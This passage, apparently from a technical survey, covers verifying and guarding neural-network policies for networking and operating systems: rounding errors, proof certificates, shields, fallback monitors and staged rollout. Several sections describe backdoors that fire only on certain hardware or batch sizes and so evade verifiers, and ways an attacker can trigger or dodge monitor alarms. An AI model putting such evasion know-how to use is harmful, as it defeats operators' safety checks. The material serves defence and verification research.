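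Ordinary policies rarely contain numbers that large. For a sum of n products, a standard worst-case estimate of the rounding error is n × 2⁻²⁴ × the sum of the products' absolute values. If a neuron has Aurora's 30 inputs and the absolute values of its products add up to 100, its sum could be wrong by about 0.0002. Later layers can enlarge the error, so a strict inequality with no margin is risky. To ensure that Aurora's output under heavy loss is below 0, an engineer can check that the rounding error in the output is less than 0.01 and then prove that the output is below −0.01.

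Monotonicity with zero tolerance has the same weakness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding could make a real verifier give false guarantees. They took images that a classifier handled well and darkened each one until MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, only just verified it as robust. They then looked for a nearby image for which rounding changed the network's answer. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network, all included in PyTorch,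 and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. The search succeeded for 8 of the 64 images with one GPU method and 32 with another, which is faster but rounds less accurately.

CROWN, which uses bound propagation, was harder to exploit because its loose bounds leave some margin for error. It certified none of the darkened digit images, and Jia and Rinard had to design a network specially to get a false proof from it.

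### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to build a backdoor that is triggered by the machine running the network rather than by its input. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and connected it so that one of the two results corrupts the network's answers. The altered network classified 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other.

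Other versions responded to the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On the same GPU, one network scored 0.11 percent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it received them in groups of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier setups on these networks:

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Setups that missed it |
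|---|---|
| Numerical precision | All ten |
| Order of addition, easy version | None |
| Order of addition, harder version | Six: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three setups of β-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest version | All ten |

The other four setups, which used DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono, caught the harder version. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since none of these methods is guaranteed to catch it. The hardest version never misbehaved on any machine they tried, so missing it is a weakness in the guarantee but has not been shown to be dangerous.

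They also identify when bound propagation holds for the deployed network. The program must always add numbers in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. A 48-neuron policy running on a single processor thread can meet these conditions much more easily than a large network on a GPU. A buyer of weights has reason to expect a neuron like this one, but an operator who trained the policy in-house has little.

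### Quantisation and compilation

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, to save time and memory. It changes the network's function much more than ordinary rounding does. Suppose a quantised Aurora can output only multiples of 1/64. Any output between −1/128 and 0 then rounds to 0, so a sender that should slow down slightly keeps its rate instead. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantised ones.

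Engineers should therefore quantise first and then verify the quantised network. Integer arithmetic helps because the order of addition doesn't change the sum unless it overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar approach for floating-point hardware. If every weight and neuron value is a multiple of a fixed step, and the step is large enough compared with the possible error, the program can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value.

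Compilation can change a network too. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual route to deployment as a conversion between formats followed by compilation for particular hardware. The compiler may reorder sums or choose a faster method of multiplication. A proof that accounts for one implementation's rounding can become invalid after a library upgrade, even if the weights are unchanged.

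Verifying the compiled network's source code directly would close much of this gap, but the tools cannot yet do this reliably. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems involving neural network code in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer on 11 percent of the problems, the wrong answer on 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

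### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of image networks, and other teams could not find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors with 26 networks trained to be wrong on chosen inputs and to resist ordinary attacks everywhere else, giving 206 hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all wrongly verified properties that these counterexamples violate.

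α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the false proofs because both relied on a library that handled one kind of averaging layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed it. An engineer who ran both tools would have learned nothing from their agreement. Checking a result with a second verifier is more informative when it shares no code with the first.

No tool returned a false result on the plain ReLU networks without image-processing layers, the ones most similar to Aurora and DeepRM. But those networks contained only 31 of the hidden counterexamples, so this is only modest reassurance.

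### Proof certificates

A verifier can make its proofs as easy to confirm as counterexamples by writing out a certificate that a much simpler program checks.

The toy network from the first section shows what a certificate contains. To prove that its output is always below 5, the verifier has to rule out an output of 5 or more in each case. In the case where c is on and d is off, the assumptions are:

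```
2a − b  ≤ −4     (the output, −2a + b + 1, is at least 5)
3a + b  ≤  3     (d is off)
−a      ≤  0     (a is never negative)
```

The certificate for this case is the three multipliers 1, 1 and 5. Multiplying each line by its multiplier and adding the results cancels a and b and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. However the verifier found the multipliers, the checker only has to confirm that they are not negative, compute the sum, and check that the cases together cover every possibility.

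*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one such certificate grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and of the numbers in them. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier can't cause the checker to accept a false proof.

A hard query can have a huge number of cases, and the full proof grows with them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but slowed the verifier by 7 to 20 percent.

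The checker also has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, which brings back the rounding problem. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point instability and has a machine-checked proof of correctness for its core.

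### Verifiers with machine-checked proofs

Proving a whole verifier correct would make certificates unnecessary, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature tool. Such a proof is feasible for a simpler method. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that certifies an image if the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes.

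Even this certifier can be wrong about a deployed network, because its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) added a constant of one million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But for 24 of those, Murray found an image within the allowed change that the network classified differently.

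The same search found no such image for the original networks. This supports the view that rounding is a small risk for a policy trained normally but a serious one for weights from an untrusted supplier. The supplier could also hide the giant constants by using several layers that each multiply by 10, which Jia and Rinard point out have the same effect as one enormous weight.

Murray's solution adds a term E, which limits the effect of rounding on the lead for every image within the allowed change:

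lead > L × ε + E

On most networks, the extra term only slightly reduced the share of test images that were both certified and classified correctly. On the digit network, this share fell from 95.40 to 95.17 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised it to 27.52 percent. The method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

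A proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the certifier that produced these results is a separate Python program with no such proof. Both certifiers are also designed for classifiers, so an engineer would have to adapt them for a policy like Aurora, which outputs a number.

### The program around the network

Engineers can review, test and refactor the code that prepares a policy's inputs and carries out its decisions like any other software.

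Aurora's sending ratio divides packets sent by packets acknowledged, so if no acknowledgement arrives, the program divides by zero. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic returns infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another inside the network gives NaN ("not a number"). Comparisons such as "less than zero" are always false for NaN, so a line that slows the sender when the output is negative would do nothing on a link that has just lost every packet. A proof of Aurora's property 3 would not reveal this fault, because it covers only finite ratios. A reviewer can find it by checking what happens when the denominator is zero.

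Units and ordering cause similar trouble. If an updated video player reports download times in milliseconds to a network trained on seconds, the network treats a 0.8-second download as one lasting more than 13 minutes. If someone re-sorts the list of bitrates from highest to lowest, the output meant to select the lowest bitrate selects the highest. George and colleagues cite studies of deep learning bugs in which many failures were simple mismatches like these, including wrong data types and inconsistent preprocessing. The verifier's proof is still correct in such cases, but it applies to a calculation that the system doesn't perform.

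Hand-written rules that override the network also belong in the review. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest including them in the transition relation, so that the proof covers the network and its overrides together.

### Analysing the code and the network together

*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) combines an analyser for C programs with one for neural networks. The program analyser works through the code and keeps a set for each variable that includes every value the variable could have. When it reaches the call to the network, it passes the possible inputs to the network analyser, which returns the possible outputs. The program analyser then continues with those outputs. It analyses each loop repeatedly until the sets stop growing.

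A combined analysis of the neural network and the program around it was tested on 26 variants of Racetrack, a simplified driving problem on a grid. The network chooses the car's acceleration, and a C program moves the car for up to 50 steps. An analysis of the C program alone has to allow for any acceleration, so it can't rule out a crash. The combined analysis proved, for most starting squares on one map, that the car reaches the goal without crashing.

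If the sets are too coarse, they include moves that the network never makes. For example, if the network can return only move 1 or move 7, recording this as "1 to 7" adds five other moves, and one of those might hit a wall. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that keeps ranges separate.

Racetrack suits this method because the C program contains the rules for how the car moves. Aurora's program doesn't describe how the network behaves, so proving that Aurora shares a link well would still require a model of the network path. The method could help with narrower questions, such as whether the code ever gives the policy an input outside the range the proof covers.

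### Making sure the right file runs

The verification results may not hold if the deployed system loads a different file, whether through a mistake or an attack. The usual protection starts with a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The operator records the hash of the verified policy, and the deployed program computes the hash of the file before loading it and checks that the two match.

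An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash as well. A digital signature prevents this. The operator signs the hash with a secret key, and the program checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures.

Quantising or compiling a policy changes its hash, so the deployed file may not match the verified one even when nothing has gone wrong. A provenance record connects the two files by listing, for each step, the hashes of the input and output files, the tool and its version, and the settings. Davis and colleagues note that neural networks depend on datasets, frameworks and pre-trained models as well as source code, so a full record starts before training.

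None of this shows that the policy is good. A policy with a planted backdoor can have a valid signature. Signatures on old versions also stay valid, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known fault unless the program also checks the version number. A provenance record can also be false, and retraining the policy may not reveal this, because two honest training runs can produce different weights.

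A hash of the weights also leaves out much of what determines the policy's behaviour. The signed package should include the code and constants that scale the inputs, the ordered list of actions, and the override rules. It should also specify the numerical precision, library versions, hardware and batch size (the number of inputs processed together), because Szász and colleagues showed that changing the batch size alone can switch a network from right answers to wrong ones.

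## Guarding the policy in operation

A correctly signed package can still contain a policy whose proofs timed out or cover only part of the operating range. Engineers can limit the harm such a policy does by surrounding it with ordinary code that works regardless of the network's weights. This code can restrict the network's output, check each action before it takes effect, or hand control to a simpler fallback controller when conditions look unfamiliar or results become poor.

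### Limits on the output

The simplest guard is a limit on the policy's actions. Orca has one built in, because its network can only scale Cubic's window by a factor between a quarter and four. A limit on each change may not be enough, though. Aurora can raise its rate by only 2.5 percent per decision, but at 20 decisions a second, it can multiply its rate by about 12 in five seconds. The sender therefore also needs a maximum and minimum rate.

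The limit also has to catch invalid numbers. If the code replaces any output above 1 with 1 and any output below −1 with −1, NaN passes through unchanged because both comparisons are false. It is safer to accept the output only if it lies between −1 and 1, and to use a safe default otherwise.

A fixed limit can exclude only actions that are wrong in every state. Sending 50 megabits per second is sensible on one link and harmful on another, so a stronger guard has to account for the current state.

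### How a shield works

A shield checks each action against the current state and replaces any that it can't show to be safe. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues built shields for simulated machines in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their main example is a pendulum that a neural network must keep upright. The state s consists of the pendulum's angle η and angular velocity ω, and the action is a force. They built the shield in two steps and then ran it alongside the network.

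**Synthesis.** The engineer chooses the form of a simple program, here θ₁η + θ₂ω. A search starts with both constants at zero, runs the program in the simulator, and compares its actions with the network's. It then adjusts the constants to bring the two closer, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. The result was:

P(s) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The program pushes against the lean, and pushes harder if the pendulum is already falling. It only has to be safe, so it can perform worse than the network.

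To prove P safe, a solver looks for a polynomial E that is a barrier certificate for P, which makes the region where E ≤ 0 an invariant that contains no unsafe state. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the tool halves the region of starting states and tries again with a new program. It repeats this around other starting states until the proved regions cover all the starting states. The final program uses if-statements to choose among the smaller programs. The pendulum needed three smaller programs when it had to stay within 23 degrees of upright.

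**Override.** At each step, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead:

```
a = network(s)
if E(predicted next state after a) ≤ 0:  use a
otherwise:                               use P(s)
```

P always keeps the system inside the region, so a safe action is always available. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the network can be any size, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

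### What the shields achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks never failed on seven of them, and there the shields never intervened but still added 2 to 9 percent to the running time. These are the other eight:

| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
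| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cartpole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shields prevented every failure and kept most of the network's advantage over the simple program. On Cartpole, the shielded network took 681 steps on average to settle, while the program alone took 1,913.

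On the oscillator, the shield intervened in almost 2 percent of steps, and 26 percent of those interventions were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary ones to the large penalty for unsafe states, which gave safety priority over the program's resemblance to the network.

A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. In a test with a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the old network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs, and a new shield prevented all the failures. Building the shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But to build the new shield, someone had to know that the pendulum was heavier. The proof covers only the equations the engineer supplies, and in this method it covers only a step-by-step approximation of them.

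### Shielding a video player

The same idea shows why shields are harder to build for Internet traffic. Suppose a video player's link never falls below m megabits per second, so a chunk of S megabits takes at most S/m seconds to arrive. If the buffer holds b seconds of video, the shield allows the chunk only if S/m ≤ b, which ensures that the picture never freezes. Once the chunk arrives, the buffer holds at least four seconds of video, the length of the new chunk. "At least four seconds in the buffer" is therefore an invariant, as long as the lowest-quality chunk always passes the shield's test.

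A chunk at the lowest quality, 300 kilobits per second, is 1.2 megabits, so the shield always allows it if m is at least 0.3. With m = 0.3, however, the shield blocks the highest quality, at 17.2 megabits per chunk, until the buffer holds 57 seconds, even when the link is very fast. With m = 1, the buffer needs only 17 seconds, but the guarantee fails whenever the link drops below 1 megabit per second. If the link can drop to zero, as it can for a phone in a tunnel, the guarantee can fail for any positive m.

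In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for operating systems. Models of an operating system are hard to write and only approximate, so engineers would have to monitor the running system anyway.

### Switching when conditions look unfamiliar

Without a reliable model, a monitor can look for signs that the policy is outside the conditions it was trained for. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Pensieve, using a simple rule based on how full the buffer is as the fallback. They compared three warning signs:

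- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A classifier learns what recent throughput looked like in training, using its average and its variability, and flags anything different. Three flags in a row trigger the switch.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, each propose an action. The monitor drops the two furthest from the average and measures how much the other three differ.
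- **Disagreement about value.** Five networks predict the future reward of a single policy, and the monitor compares their predictions in the same way.

The experiments used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four sets of artificial ones. When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the buffer rule in all six cases. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing bitrates at random.

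To compare the monitors fairly, Rotman and colleagues tuned them so that Pensieve performed equally well with each one in familiar conditions. There, it did better than the buffer rule but worse than Pensieve without a monitor. In the mismatched cases, all three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Monitoring the inputs gave the best average and the best worst case, while monitoring disagreement about value gave the highest single result.

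Disagreement about actions worked badly as an alarm signal, and average performance with it was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the alarm threshold had to be set too high to be useful because separately trained policies can all be good and still act differently. This is a reason for caution about the method of Amir and colleagues, which assumes that good policies make similar decisions. However, their verifier compared copies of Aurora over a whole range of inputs before deployment, which is a different test from comparing copies of Pensieve on one observation at a time.

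Each check took 0.5 to 4 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a video player, which has seconds to make a decision, but a network card with one or two microseconds could not run any of these monitors on every decision.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of observations in familiar conditions, and three flags in a row trigger the fallback. If flags were independent, the probability of wrongly flagging any given three consecutive observations would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A two-hour film has 1,800 chunks, so about 1.4 percent of films would include an unnecessary switch to the fallback.

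But consecutive observations share most of their data, so false flags come in clusters. Suppose each false flag has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another:

```
clusters starting per chunk     0.02 × 0.2      = 0.004
clusters reaching three flags   0.004 × 0.8²    = 0.00256
false switches per film         1,800 × 0.00256 ≈ 4.6
```

About 99 percent of films now include a false switch to the fallback, and the rule for returning to the learned policy matters as much as the alarm threshold. The learned policy controls only about 21 percent of the viewing time if the player stays on the fallback until the film ends, but about 93 percent if the player returns to the policy after two minutes.

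Most alarms can be false even when the flags are independent. If one film in 1,000 involves unfamiliar conditions and the monitor catches 95 percent of those, it will switch correctly 95 times in 100,000 films and wrongly about 1,400 times.

The harm from each false switch depends on how much better the policy is than the fallback. Among Puffer's viewers, Pensieve and the buffer rule stalled about equally often, so a false switch would have done little harm, but the operator could then run the buffer rule all the time.

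### Checking the data, the model and the results

Some policies keep learning after deployment, so engineers can't fully check them beforehand. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the policy in the real system and falling back on a simple, known-safe policy whenever the system enters an unsafe region.

SOL, Microsoft's framework for learning programs on cloud servers, applies several checks at once. It rejects readings outside their possible range, tests whether the model's recent predictions were good, and gives every prediction an expiry time. A separate loop carries out the actions, so it can still act safely if the model crashes or stalls. That loop also checks the effect on customers' programs directly. Wang and colleagues injected faults to see what the checks were worth:

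| Program and fault | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overclocking: 5% of readings invalid | Performance 17% lower | No loss |
| Overclocking: model always picks the top speed | Power use 268% higher | 18% higher |
| Overclocking: prediction 30 seconds late | Power use 36% higher | 3% higher |
| Lending idle processor cores: misleading training data | Delays up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |

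The power figure of 268 percent comes from a program that mostly waits for a disk and gains nothing from a faster processor. The broken model did no harm on a program that does benefit from one. The researchers also chose the faults and the checks together, so the table shows that each check works on the fault it was designed for but provides little evidence about faults nobody expected.

Saxena and colleagues argue that SOL ties its checks too closely to one learning program, because several such programs may together cause unfair scheduling or slow memory. Their "guardrails" are separate rules for the operating system's kernel, each pairing a property with an action. The action can record the problem, replace the policy, retrain it, or lower the priority of other tasks.

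One example guardrail monitors LinnOS, a neural network that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly, so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often LinnOS has sent requests to a drive that turned out to be slow. If the rate is above 5 percent, the guardrail turns the network off. In the one experiment reported, average delay fell after the network was turned off.

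The rule as printed has no way to switch LinnOS back on. While the network is off, the system also gets no new evidence of whether the network's predictions have improved. SOL avoids this by letting a failing model keep making predictions but blocking those predictions from taking effect.

Kernel guardrails are still mostly research. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article by a team developing a learning-based operating system, lists monitors inside the kernel among its research directions. Linux already has a narrower protection, described in the kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*. Users can load their own scheduler while the system runs, and Linux restores the default one if that scheduler causes an error or leaves a waiting task stalled.

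### How guards fail

Checks on results can measure harm only after it has happened. In a patch for the Linux mechanism, Heo set the default limit on how long a task may wait at 30 seconds, which is also the maximum. A scheduler that makes every task wait 20 seconds would never trigger it. One of SOL's programs moves rarely used data to slower memory. When its model was temporarily wrong, the check on results took several minutes to restore normal speed, whereas the check on the model's accuracy prevented the slowdown.

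A fallback controller may take over when the system is already in a bad state. Suppose Pensieve requests a chunk of 17.2 megabits with eight seconds in the buffer, and the link then drops to 1 megabit per second. Unless the player can cancel the download, the picture freezes for about nine seconds whichever controller is in charge. Similarly, a sender that takes over from Aurora may start with a queue that is already full. Zhu and colleagues' shield avoids this problem by acting before the system leaves the region where the fallback is proved safe, which a monitor that waits for three bad observations cannot guarantee.

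**Oscillation.** In the eight-car platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after the shield corrected it, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) warns that a fallback and a main controller can interfere with each other so much that a vehicle makes no progress towards its goal. Saxena and colleagues describe a similar risk that, with several guardrails, correcting one violation can cause another.

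Engineers can reduce oscillation between the policy and its fallback by setting a stricter condition for returning to the policy than for leaving it. For example, the system could switch to the fallback when the error rate passes 5 percent and return only after the rate has stayed below 2 percent for ten minutes. Engineers still have to test the policy, the fallback and the switching rule together, since two controllers that each work well alone can perform badly when a system alternates between them.

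An attacker who knows the alarm rule can trigger the alarm deliberately. For instance, a router could add unusual delays until a sender switches from its learned policy to the fallback, Vegas, and then exploit Vegas, which used only 48 percent of the link on its worst trace in Chen and colleagues' tests. The fallback therefore has to be acceptable under attack as well. Automatic retraining is riskier, because an attacker who can trigger it may also supply the new data. Saxena and colleagues note that the system must stop malicious programs from forcing frequent retraining. An attacker can also avoid the alarm by keeping every monitored value within its normal range while causing harm.

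### Rolling out in stages

Operators can find some of these faults before they affect many users by giving the policy control gradually.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the policy receives live observations, but the old controller acts | Crashes, slow decisions, invalid outputs, false alarms | Anything caused by the policy's own actions |
| A small, randomly chosen share of traffic | Harmful loops, bad handovers to the fallback, large drops in performance | Rare failures, small differences, interactions between copies of the policy |
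| Full deployment with automatic rollback | Problems of scale and changes over time | Harm too small or too slow to trigger the rollback |

During shadow running, the old rule still controls the player and keeps its buffer full. A version of Pensieve that would soon empty the buffer therefore keeps observing a full one, and its choices may look aggressive but harmless. Shadow running is still a good time to measure how often the monitors raise false alarms, because those alarms don't affect viewers.

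Running the policy on a small share of traffic lets its actions affect what it observes next. By the 3/n rule, though, the trial needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of including a fault that affects one session in 10,000. Even a long trial can miss faults that appear when copies of the policy compete. If 1 percent of senders use the policy, two random senders on the same link will both be using it in only one case in 10,000. A laboratory test in which every sender runs the new policy can check for these faults.

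Linux supports this stage for schedulers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an operator can apply a new scheduler only to tasks that have opted in and leave the rest on the default.

For automatic rollback, the operator should choose the measurements and thresholds before the rollout starts, because they may be tempted to explain away bad results later. The rollback has to restore the whole package, including the input code and the guards, since old weights may not work with new input code.

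It also has to undo what the policy has already done to the system. SOL requires every learning program to come with a clean-up function that operators can run at any time, even if the program has crashed and they know nothing about how it works. The overclocking program's clean-up function returns every processor core to its normal speed. The memory program's function can't always undo everything, because it moves data back only until the fast memory is full. Operators can find such limits early by triggering a rollback on purpose while the policy still controls only a small share of traffic.
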